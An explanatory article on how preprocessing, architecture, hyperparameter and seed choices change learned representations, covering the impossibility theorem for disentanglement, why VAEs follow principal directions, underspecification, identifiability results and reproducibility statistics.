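# How preprocessing, architecture and hyperparameter choices change the results of representation learning, and what that means for reproducibility

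## What is a learned representation, and which choices go into making one?

A learned representation is the vector of numbers that a trained network produces for an input, and that later analysis uses in place of the raw data. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a grid of 150,528 numbers. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns it into a vector of 2,048 numbers. Anyone who wants to sort photographs by species or find similar ones can then work with this vector instead of the pixels. In 2013, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the aim informally, saying that the vector should "make it easier to extract useful information when building classifiers or other predictors" (quoted in Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*). The approach is most useful where labels are expensive, as in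 medicine, because the network can learn from unlabelled data first.

The encoder is the network that maps an input to its representation, and its main body is often called the backbone. Formally, the encoder is a function f that maps an observation x to a code f(x), a list of m numbers. Two groups can start from the same images, follow the same published method and still get different functions f, because the method specifies only some of the steps between the image file and the final score.

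### One photograph, from file to score

A research group that wants to train an encoder on photographs first has to decide which collection to use, at what resolution, and which pictures to hold back for testing. Authors nearly always name the collection. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that 91% of the empirical papers from 2024 used at least one open dataset. Authors describe the split between training and test data less reliably. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce the results of 22 highly cited AI papers, spending up to 40 hours on each, and found that four did not describe how the data had been split.

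Preprocessing is everything done to a picture before it reaches the encoder. Some of it is routine, such as rescaling pixel values from the range 0–255 to one centred on zero. Some of it, called augmentation, deliberately distorts the picture or removes parts of it. In *Self-Supervised Learning with an Information Maximization Criterion* (2022), the encoder trains on two altered copies of every picture. Each copy is a random crop, enlarged to the original size and then, at random, mirrored, shifted in colour, turned grey, blurred or solarised (an effect that inverts bright tones). One copy of the dog may show a grey, blurred ear and the other a mirrored hind leg. The paper uses two other, milder pipelines when it later tests the encoder, with random crops and flips for the pictures that train the final classifier and a plain central crop for those that score it. Papers usually list the operations,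 but each operation also has a strength and a probability, which may appear only in the supplement, as they do in *Disentangling the Effects of Data Augmentation and Format Transform in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023).

The next choices are the encoder's architecture, its size and the length of its output. Papers routinely report the architecture, but the choice of which layer's output to use as the representation is less visible. SimCLR, a popular method from 2020, attaches a small extra network called the projector to the encoder and applies the training objective to the projector's output. After training, users discard the projector because the encoder's output works better on later tasks, as Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*. The projector also has its own settings, such as the length of its output. *Self-Supervised Learning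 with an Information Maximization Criterion* uses 64 numbers for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 512 for the far larger ImageNet.

The objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, and it is usually what a paper means by its "method". Around it sits the training recipe: the optimiser, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how many pictures inform each update), and the length and schedule of training. One recipe in *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) has batches of 512 pictures and 800 passes through the data. There is also the seed, a number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the pictures. Authors tend to print the headline settings and leave out others. Balestriero and colleagues warn that self-supervised learning has many "moving pieces" that may change key properties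 of the representation and that published work does not always describe well. In their 22 attempts, Gundersen and colleagues ran into missing hyperparameters or experiment settings six times and unspecified seeds four times. (A hyperparameter is any setting that the researcher fixes before training, as opposed to a weight that the network learns.)

By this point the group has many trained encoders, because it has tried several settings and perhaps several seeds, and it must choose which to report. The number of configurations it tried is its tuning budget. A group that tries two hundred configurations of its own method and three of a rival's gives its own method a large advantage, and the final table may not show this. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gil, 2022), a review of 41 such design choices, cites an estimate that authors at two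 major conferences tuned about 45% of hyperparameters by hand. A hand search seldom leaves a record that someone else could follow. Some conferences now press for such a record. On the checklist reprinted in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026), authors declare whether they have stated the number and range of values tried and the criterion for choosing among them.

To find out what the chosen representation holds, the group freezes the encoder and trains a probe, a small model that predicts something of interest (here, "dog") from the vector alone. The probe is usually a linear classifier. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) explains that such a classifier has little power of its own, so a good result must come mostly from the representation. It also reports that some groups had not released their evaluation code. The group must also choose the type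 of probe and its settings. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) evaluates encoders with a linear probe, a two-layer probe and a nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a picture by its closest neighbours among the vectors. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the researchers tried every neighbourhood size from 1 to 15 and kept the best result. This is sensible, but another group that fixed the size at 5 could report a lower score for the same encoder.

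The results table shows one number, or an average over several seeds with some measure of spread. Readers can now reconstruct a good deal more of the steps behind that result than they could a decade ago. Coakley and colleagues found a link to code in 69% of empirical papers from 2024, against 13% in 2014, though they counted any link, even if the code was incomplete. Only 1.7% of the 2024 papers documented all seven items on the study's list, which does not include seeds or preprocessing.

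### Four families of methods

A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs the encoder with a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus β times a penalty that pulls the codes towards a simple fixed distribution, usually independent Gaussian noise. In the β-VAE variant, the researcher sets β. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the code, and most papers use the mean as the representation. This choice matters because Locatello and colleagues found that, for most methods, the entries of randomly sampled codes became less correlated as the penalty grew, while the entries of the mean became more correlated.

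Self-supervised methods learn from unlabelled data by solving a task whose answers are already in the data. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR train the encoder to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar vectors for different pictures. BYOL also matches the vectors of two altered copies, but does not use pairs of different pictures. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden patches of a picture.

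Causal representation learning assumes that a few real variables, the ground-truth factors, influence one another and together generate each observation through an unknown mixing function. The goal is to recover those factors and often the graph of influences between them. Many of these methods come with a proof that recovery is possible under stated assumptions. However, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on an optical experiment with known inputs and report that preprocessing and implementation decisions had a "drastic effect" on some of the methods.

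Sparse autoencoders are trained on the internal activations of an already trained network, typically a language model. They convert each activation vector into a much longer vector with only a few nonzero entries, and learn to reconstruct the original from those entries. Researchers then treat each entry, or "feature", as a candidate concept. They choose both the length of the longer vector and how sparse it should be.

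### Three scores

Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. Computing it requires labels, but no knowledge of how the data were generated.

The other two scores compare the code with ground-truth factors, so they apply only to simulations and controlled experiments. R² is the share of a factor's variance that a probe can predict from the code. If z is the true value, p the probe's prediction and z̄ the average of z, then

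R² = 1 − Σ(z − p)² / Σ(z − z̄)².

A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) asks for more, namely one entry of the code for each factor. The calculation, as set out in *CausalVerse* (2025) and *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026), begins with the correlation between every factor and every entry, ignoring signs. It then finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total, and the score is the average correlation over the matched pairs. Suppose the true factors are the brightness of a lamp and the angle of a filter, and the code has two entries:

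| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Angle | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Matching brightness to entry 1 and angle to entry 2 gives (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25. The opposite matching gives (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85, which is higher, so the MCC is 0.85. The minus sign doesn't lower the score, because an entry that falls as the factor rises holds the same information as one that rises with it.

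R² and MCC can differ for the same code. Suppose brightness b and angle a vary independently with equal variance, and the code's two entries are (b + a)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. A linear probe recovers both factors exactly, by adding and subtracting the entries, so R² is 1 for each. But every absolute correlation in the table is now 0.71, so the MCC is also 0.71. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) explains that R² with a linear probe is high for any code from which a linear formula can retrieve the factors, whereas MCC is lower when the entries mix them.

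They also show that MCC can mislead. When the true factors are strongly correlated, a thoroughly mixed code can score as high as 0.97. Purely random codes also score above zero, and their scores rise as the code gets more entries or the researcher uses fewer samples. MCC also has variants, so two papers that report it can have measured slightly different things. Some researchers correlate ranks instead of raw values, some compute R² with a non-linear probe, and *CausalVerse* adds a version of MCC for codes with more entries than factors.

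### Three meanings of "reproducible"

The terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" are not used consistently. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code, and "replicability" for studies that gather their own data. The computing society ACM used the two terms the opposite way from other fields until 2020, when it swapped them, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). It is safer to state which activity is meant: rerunning the same code, re-implementing the method from the paper, or looking for the same conclusion on new data.

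Seeds, software versions and hardware can all make a rerun give different results. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a graphics processor that performs many additions at once does not always finish them in the same order. Fixing the seed helps only on one machine. The review by Gundersen and colleagues cites cases where the same seed gave different results on different platforms. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes an experiment in which 16 training runs of LeNet5, a small image classifier, used identical hyperparameters but reached accuracies ranging from 8.6% to 99.0%. Even a successful rerun is weak evidence for the original claim, because the same code on the same data can repeat the same error (*Reproducibility in Machine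 Learning-based Research*, 2024).

Re-implementation can fail because of details the paper left out, such as the strength of an augmentation, a hyperparameter or a library's default. In their review, Gundersen and colleagues mention a case in which a library's documentation misdescribed how it set initial weights, and the results did not hold in another library. In their replication study, six of the seven papers that shared both code and data were at least partly reproducible, compared with five of the fifteen that shared only data. These numbers are small, and authors who share code may be more careful in other ways, but the difference makes sense because code records choices that the text of a paper omits.

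Testing on new data can reveal the effects of other choices. Settings tuned on one dataset may suit only that dataset, and an encoder can come to depend on photographers' tendency to centre their subject. Even splitting the same data differently can matter. For programs that parse sentences, the same review reports differences of 2% to 12% between the standard test split and random ones. Research on reproducibility seldom focuses on this kind of robustness. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers on scientific rigour by main topic, and only 4% dealt chiefly with whether the original code gives similar results on different data.

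Raff and colleagues also describe a case from metric learning, which trains encoders to place similar items close together. Papers in the field had credited large gains to new objectives, but a 2020 re-examination found that many had also changed the optimiser or added new layers, so comparisons with older work exaggerated the objective's contribution. The same doubt applies to any table that ranks representations, since a difference between two papers' scores may come from the method or from other choices in the experiment.

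## Why can the same data yield different representations?

Take the lamp and the filter again, and suppose that brightness b and angle a produce a collection of photographs. The two are independent, and both follow a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives the two mixtures that left R² at 1 but lowered the MCC:

u = (b − a)/√2 and v = (b + a)/√2.

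Suppose a process generates photographs from two independent standard Gaussian variables, b and a. Define u = (b − a)/√2 and v = (b + a)/√2. The joint density of b and a depends only on b² + a², which equals u² + v², so u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A second process could therefore start from u and v, compute b = (u + v)/√2 and a = (v − u)/√2, and then continue as the first does. Both processes produce every photograph with the same probability, so a researcher with only the photographs, even a billion of them, could not tell which pair was the real one. Training an encoder on the photographs does not add the missing information.

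Locatello and colleagues proved that a suitable mixture of b and a exists even when their distribution isn't Gaussian. A 45-degree turn works for the Gaussian because its cloud of points is round. If b and a were spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would fill a square, and the same turn would stand the square on its corner, which changes the distribution, so a different mixture would be needed.

### The impossibility theorem

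Their Theorem 1 concerns a vector z of two or more independent factors, whose density is therefore a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). For any such density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every factor (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

The proof constructs f by a detour through the Gaussian case. Take two evenly spread factors with the values (0.84, 0.50):

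1. Replace each factor by the probability that it takes a smaller value. The results always spread evenly between 0 and 1. These two factors do so already, so they stay at (0.84, 0.50).
2. Convert each number to the standard Gaussian value that has this probability below it. This gives about (1.00, 0.00).
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, 0.71), and the distribution is still a standard Gaussian.
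4. Undo step 2 and then step 1. The final values are (0.76, 0.76).

If the first factor drops to 0.50 and the second stays the same, the output moves from (0.76, 0.76) to (0.50, 0.50). Changing one factor has changed both entries, yet over the whole dataset the outputs are still spread evenly over the square. Infinitely many orthogonal matrices have no zero entries, so there are infinitely many such functions.

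Suppose an unsupervised method recovers z perfectly from the photographs, with one entry for each factor. In a second world, where the true factors are f(z), the photographs have the same distribution. The method therefore learns the same code there, but every entry now mixes all the factors. So no method that uses only the observations can succeed on every possible dataset.

Locatello and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem does not imply that such methods fail on real data, because the processes behind real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem shows that success needs an inductive bias, meaning something that makes the method prefer one solution among several that fit equally well, and a dataset that suits that bias. It covers only independent factors, although the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns only how the code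 arranges information. An invertible f loses no information, so the mixing lowers the MCC but need not hurt a flexible probe. The basic difficulty was already known in nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture, where Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result in 1999.

### Why variational autoencoders line up with directions of variance

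Variational autoencoders often do separate the factors in standard test datasets, so they must have a bias that suits those datasets. For some years nobody could identify it. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) still listed the reason why the axes of the code matched factors that people recognise as unknown. The training objective did not seem to explain the match, because when the target distribution for the codes is a standard Gaussian, rotating the code and having the decoder reverse the rotation leaves the idealised objective unchanged.

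In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) found the explanation in an implementation detail. The encoder's covariance matrix is diagonal, meaning that the noise it adds to a code is uncorrelated between entries. They assume that researchers chose a diagonal matrix mainly to keep the computation simple. But this choice also makes the axes of the noise parallel to the axes of the code, so rotating the code can change the training loss.

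The noise makes reconstruction worse, but the penalty term grows as the noise shrinks, so training has to divide a limited amount of precision among the entries. Rolínek and colleagues work through a small decoder that turns a code (x, y) into three outputs:

(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise with variances σx² and σy² causes an expected squared error of (16 + 9 + 25)σx² + (1 + 1 + 1)σy², or 50σx² + 3σy². If the penalty holds the product σx²σy² at 1, the error is smallest when σx² and σy² are in the ratio 3 to 50, which gives 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to compensate changes the coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4. Without noise, the two versions would reconstruct the data equally well. The lowest error for any rotation is about 23.2, which occurs when x and y change the output in perpendicular directions.

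Rolínek and colleagues prove a version of this for nonlinear decoders that holds for small changes around each data point. With a linear decoder, the result is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The proof assumes that every entry is either precise or ignored by the decoder. This is roughly true in practice. On five datasets, the penalty stayed within 3% of its value under that assumption for more than 90% of training.

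They also tested the explanation by giving the encoder a full covariance matrix, so that rotating the representation again leaves the training objective unchanged. On dSprites, a standard set of pictures of simple shapes, the disentanglement score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder without noise. On a synthetic dataset with a linear mixing function, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71. Most of the advantage on dSprites therefore came from using a diagonal covariance matrix, a choice that a paper might describe in half a line. The standard version's scores on dSprites also varied, with a spread of ±0.15.

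A bias towards directions of variance helps only if the factors lie along those directions. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) reports that they do in the classical test datasets. The researchers altered each image slightly, in a way that preserved all the factors but changed the pattern of variance. The leading variational methods then failed to separate the factors, while the performance of a non-variational method did not change. Good scores on the original datasets are therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on data with a different pattern of variance, and any preprocessing step that rescales the inputs may change that pattern.

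### Equal scores, different networks

The same situation is common with encoders whose biases researchers cannot describe so exactly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Because their validation scores are equally good, incidental choices such as the initial weights or the learning-rate schedule determine which predictor training produces.

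The starting weights can change what a model learns from the same data. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data the two inputs always equal each other and the target. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Because the inputs are equal, it changes both weights by the same amount. If it starts at (0, 0), it ends at (0.5, 0.5), and if it starts at (1, −1), it ends at (1.5, −0.5). For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 1.5.

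D'Amour and colleagues give a less artificial example from epidemiology. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with a five-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 with a ten-day period. Both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well, but the standard model predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and 40% with the second. In their simulations, the initial guess for the infectious period determined the forecast, and forecasts that fitted the early data identically could differ by orders of magnitude at the peak.

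To see whether large networks behave this way, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the seed. They then tested all fifty networks on ordinary pictures, corrupted pictures, and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test pictures | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
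| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The fifty networks' accuracy varied over twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones. If the training data alone had caused the errors on corrupted pictures, all fifty networks should have had the same weakness. The table also shows that the seed has little effect on some properties, such as accuracy under altered brightness.

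Pretrained models can also differ from one training run to the next. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. The hundred models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But they differed in how closely their associations between gender and profession matched US employment figures, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

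Another of their cases concerns preprocessing. Genetic risk scores often use one variant to stand for a cluster of variants that people tend to inherit together. The team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different variants as stand-ins. All performed similarly on British test data, but their accuracy varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the best predictor on British data would hardly have helped to find one that worked well on the non-British group.

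These experiments compare predictions, but two networks might make similar predictions while representing the inputs differently. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines this for a class of models that includes ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. These models hold a vector for each input and one for each possible output, and the product of the two determines the output's probability. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, their representations are identical up to an invertible linear transformation. The paper proves that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee that the representations are even close to linearly related. When a classifier puts almost all the probability on one label, rearranging which wrong labels lie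 close to the right one barely changes any probability, but it can move the clusters of inputs so that no linear transformation restores them. As the label vectors get longer, the difference in probabilities tends to zero while the representations stay just as dissimilar.

They found the same pattern in practice. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 performed similarly, but some had very different representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations, so an encoder's width affects how repeatable its representation is.

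### How extra information restores identifiability

Factors are identifiable if any two models that meet the stated assumptions and produce the same distribution of observations can differ only in harmless ways, such as the order or scale of the factors. Identifiability theorems rely on extra information to rule out models that produce the same distribution with rotated factors.

In the lamp and filter example, each photograph could also carry a label for the day. Suppose brightness and angle both have variance 1 on Monday, while on Tuesday brightness has variance 4 and angle still has variance 1. The rotated variables u and v are independent on Monday, but on Tuesday their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and each has variance 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Only rotations that leave brightness and angle unmixed give independent variables on both days. If both variances had risen to 4, the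 label would not have helped, so the theorems require the factors to vary with the label in sufficiently different ways. The same idea applies to nonlinear mixing, but under stricter conditions. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, lists time segments, class labels and experimental conditions as suitable labels, and explains that with enough diversity they determine the factors up to their order and a separate distortion of each.

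Other kinds of information work in a similar way. Two cameras may record the same object from different sides, so that both views share some factors. In a video, some factors stay the same from one frame to the next. In an experiment, a researcher may change the lamp but not the filter, so that the distribution of angles does not change. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) treat all of these as one principle in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*. The researcher knows that some property of certain factors is constant across a group of observations, and trains an encoder that respects this and keeps enough information about those factors. They derive 30 earlier theorems as special cases. They also argue that the constancy need not have a causal origin, and illustrate this in simulations with "ninterventions", artificial changes that keep the right distributions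 constant but make no sense as causal interventions.

The encoder often does not recover each factor as a separate entry. If two views share brightness and angle, the theory guarantees that this pair is separated from everything else, but the two may be mixed with each other in any way. Factors that no known constancy covers generally remain undetermined. The researcher must also decide how strongly to enforce the constancy. Yao and colleagues used videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affected grooming. In one of their two set-ups, the bias of the estimate was as large as the true effect when they did not enforce the constancy. It fell to 20% of the effect, on average, when they gave that part of the objective a weight of 100, but the results got worse again beyond a certain weight.

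With weaker assumptions about the experiment, researchers usually need more data sources or recover the underlying factors less precisely. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow each environment to alter several unknown factors at once. The environment only has to change how other factors influence these, not cut off that influence. They still recover the full graph of influences when the noise is additive and Gaussian, but a recovered factor may be a mixture of the true factor and some of its direct causes. For three factors in a chain, one of the theorem's two conditions on the environments requires nine that are sufficiently different.

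### What the recovery theorems leave out

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the learned model matches the distribution of the observations exactly, which in practice requires unlimited data. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, note that even for linear models, researchers know little about how accurate the estimates are with limited data. They found only one earlier work with error bounds for causal representation learning. Its bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations, so halving the bound takes sixteen times the data.

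Their own method does better in a setting where the measurements are a noiseless linear mixture of the factors. Each experiment holds an unknown subset of the factors fixed. A fixed factor adds no variation, so the measurements spread in fewer directions. The method compares these directions across experiments to identify which factors each one held fixed. The single direction shared by all the experiments in which a given factor varied then shows how that factor enters the measurements. For every pair of factors, some experiment must fix the first and not the second, and another must do the reverse. Six well-designed experiments are enough for up to 20 factors, and the number needed grows logarithmically with the number of factors. The method also needs a baseline without interventions, recorded at two noise levels that affect every factor in a different proportion, which is the same as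 the Monday and Tuesday condition.

The average error per factor in the estimated mixing function is then at most of the order

√(r · log(pn) / n),

where p is the number of measured variables and r is the largest number of factors left free in any experiment. Halving this error takes roughly four times the data. Recovering the graph of influences is harder, because the weakest influence must exceed a threshold of order √(d² · log(pn)/n), where d is the number of factors. Twice as many factors therefore need about four times the data. These formulas omit constant multipliers, so they describe how the error shrinks without telling anyone whether 1,000 observations are enough. The user also has to set two cut-offs, one for counting shared directions and one for deciding which influences are real, and the theory gives only their order of magnitude.

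The evidence for nonlinear encoders is thinner. Jiang derives a similar rule for nonlinear mixing with auxiliary labels, in which the error (1 minus the MCC) should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the trained networks did not follow it. Across 15 training configurations with 500 to 10,000 samples, the error barely fell at best and rose in most cases. Longer training lowered the MCC from 0.47 after 1,000 steps to 0.35 after 20,000. When training began near the true solution, the error did fall, from 0.58 to 0.51, but the rule predicts a fall to about 0.13. Jiang attributes the gap to optimisation and regards the theory as confirmed by other experiments, which is hard to accept because the experiments contradict each other. In one, 5,000 samples suffice for an error of 0.10 with ten factors, while in another the error is above 0.5 with the same number of samples and factors.

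The theorems also don't account for the bias of the encoder that a researcher trains. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that this bias can keep training from recovering factors that are provably identifiable. An earlier theorem guarantees that piecewise linear mixing functions of Gaussian factors are identifiable up to a linear transformation. Buchholz and Schölkopf built such a function to imitate a swirl, a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre. A swirl doesn't change a round Gaussian distribution, so the mixed data had almost the same distribution as the factors. When they started a variational autoencoder at the correct answer, training moved it to a simple orthogonal transformation of the data. The theorem still held, but the imitation swirl changed the data distribution too little to outweigh the autoencoder's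 bias towards simple functions.

Piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. A mixing function that the theorem covers can therefore be almost identical to an unidentifiable one, and a tiny violation of the assumptions can make the guarantee worthless. Buchholz and Schölkopf have a more robust result for mixing functions that preserve small distances and angles, as rolling up a sheet of paper does. If the function preserves them exactly and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the factors can be recovered without labels, up to order and reflection. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the entangled alternatives would need a mixing function that distorts distances. Buchholz and Schölkopf proved that if the true function distorts distances only slightly, the factors are still approximately recoverable. Their result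 does not yet cover limited data or slightly dependent factors.

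## What can data preparation change on its own?

Suppose a researcher takes two measurements of many objects. The first has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Principal component analysis can reduce each object to its position along the direction of greatest variance. If the variances are s₁ and s₂ and the covariance is c, the angle θ between this direction and the first axis satisfies

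tan 2θ = 2c / (s₁ − s₂).

Since tan 2θ is 2/3, θ is about 17 degrees. One colleague standardises the data by dividing each measurement by its standard deviation. Another records the first measurement in centimetres instead of millimetres, which divides its values by 10.

| Preparation | Variances | Covariance | Angle of main direction | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 1 | 1 | 17° | 86% |
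| Standardised | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 45° | 75% |
| First measurement divided by 10 | 0.04 and 1 | 0.1 | 84° | 97% |

The objects and the correlation of 0.5 between the two measurements are the same in all three versions of the data, but the main feature changes. It is mostly the first measurement in the raw data, an equal mix of both after standardising, and almost entirely the second measurement after the change of units. The objects' scores on the main feature before and after the change of units have a correlation of only 0.62.

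Variational autoencoders have the same problem, because the noise in their codes makes them follow directions of variance. Multiplying every pixel value by the same number k can also change their results, even though it leaves the principal directions unchanged. The decoder can scale its output to match, so the squared reconstruction error is multiplied by k², while the penalty on the codes stays the same. Minimising k² × error + β × penalty is equivalent to minimising error + (β/k²) × penalty on the original data. Converting pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by 255², or about 65,000. Two papers that train with squared error and both report β = 4 may have weighted the penalty very differently if they scaled their pixels differently.

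### Whitening

Like standardising, whitening gives every variable variance 1, but it also rotates and rescales the data so that no two variables are correlated. In the example above, the cloud of points would become round, and principal component analysis would have no main direction to find. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Whitening removes much of this shared brightness, which makes edges stand out.

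In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Ng and Lee (2011) trained four learning algorithms on small image patches, with and without whitening. They also varied the number of features, the patch size and the spacing between patches, to compare the effects of these choices with that of the algorithm. Whitening was crucial for the two clustering algorithms, k-means and Gaussian mixtures. For the two kinds of neural network, its effect was less clear and shrank as the number of features grew.

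All four algorithms improved with more features. K-means, the simplest of the four, only looks for cluster centres, yet it performed best. With whitening and 4,000 features, it reached 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, beating the more elaborate deep networks of the time. A comparison on unwhitened patches would have understated k-means' performance, and readers could easily have attributed the difference to the algorithm rather than the preprocessing.

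### Small changes to the images

Rescaling and whitening change a whole dataset in an obvious way. The altered images with which Zietlow and colleagues defeated the leading variational methods differ only slightly from the originals. To design them, the researchers started from the fact that training the same autoencoder with different seeds gives very different results. Some runs separate the factors and others mix them, although both kinds of code are good enough to reconstruct the images. A slight push might therefore decide which solution training finds. They built the push in three steps:

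1. Train a β-VAE several times on the original images, and keep the run that separates the factors best and the run that mixes them most.
2. Train another network to add a faint pattern to each image, so that the altered image becomes easier to reconstruct from the mixed code and harder to reconstruct from the separated one.
3. Add the patterns to the whole dataset and train new models on it from scratch.

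The pattern could change a pixel by at most 0.1 in dSprites and 0.175 in Shapes3D, a dataset of simple coloured objects in a room. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same maximum size. They measured separation with the mutual information gap. For each factor, this score is the difference in information about the factor between the most informative code entry and the second most informative, divided by the factor's entropy. It is 1 if each factor has its own entry and near 0 if the information is spread across entries. The table gives the averages over ten seeds for Shapes3D.

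| Method | Original images | Designed patterns | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL (not variational) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

PCL, a contrastive method that learns from how the factors change over time, scores below three of the variational methods on the original images but beats all of them by a wide margin on the altered images. The result for SlowVAE is the most surprising. It also uses changes over time and has an identifiability proof, yet its good score on the original images seems to have depended largely on how their variance was arranged.

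Tuning each method's main hyperparameter did not fully restore the score. A much stronger penalty recovered some of it, but only once the models had begun to switch off entries of the code. The researchers discarded runs with fewer active entries than factors, since such a code cannot give every factor its own entry.

Zietlow and colleagues needed the true factors to design these patterns, so the experiment shows how fragile the methods can be, but not how often ordinary preprocessing does this much harm. The noise control is closer to everyday practice, and its effect depended on the dataset. Noise did no harm to the variational methods on Shapes3D, but on dSprites it lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14 and FactorVAE's from 0.27 to 0.16. The designed patterns lowered FactorVAE's score less, to 0.20. The researchers attribute the harm from noise to the low variation among dSprites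 images, which means noise can drown out minor factors such as orientation.

### Augmentation as a choice of what to ignore

SimCLR trains the encoder to match two altered copies of a picture, so the encoder learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. If they change colour, the representation will hold less information about colour. That makes it easier to recognise a dog in any light, but harder to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

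Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), who introduced SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, tested image alterations singly and in pairs. In a simplified set-up, they trained encoders on ImageNet and scored them with a linear probe. Accuracy was 33.1% with random crops alone, 18.8% with colour distortion alone and 56.3% with both. They argue that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without colour distortion an encoder can match them by comparing colour distributions and learn nothing about shapes.

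Raising the strength of the distortion from one eighth of the standard setting to the full setting increased SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network from 77.0% to 75.7%. The best way to prepare the images therefore depended on the training objective, even with the same dataset and encoder architecture.

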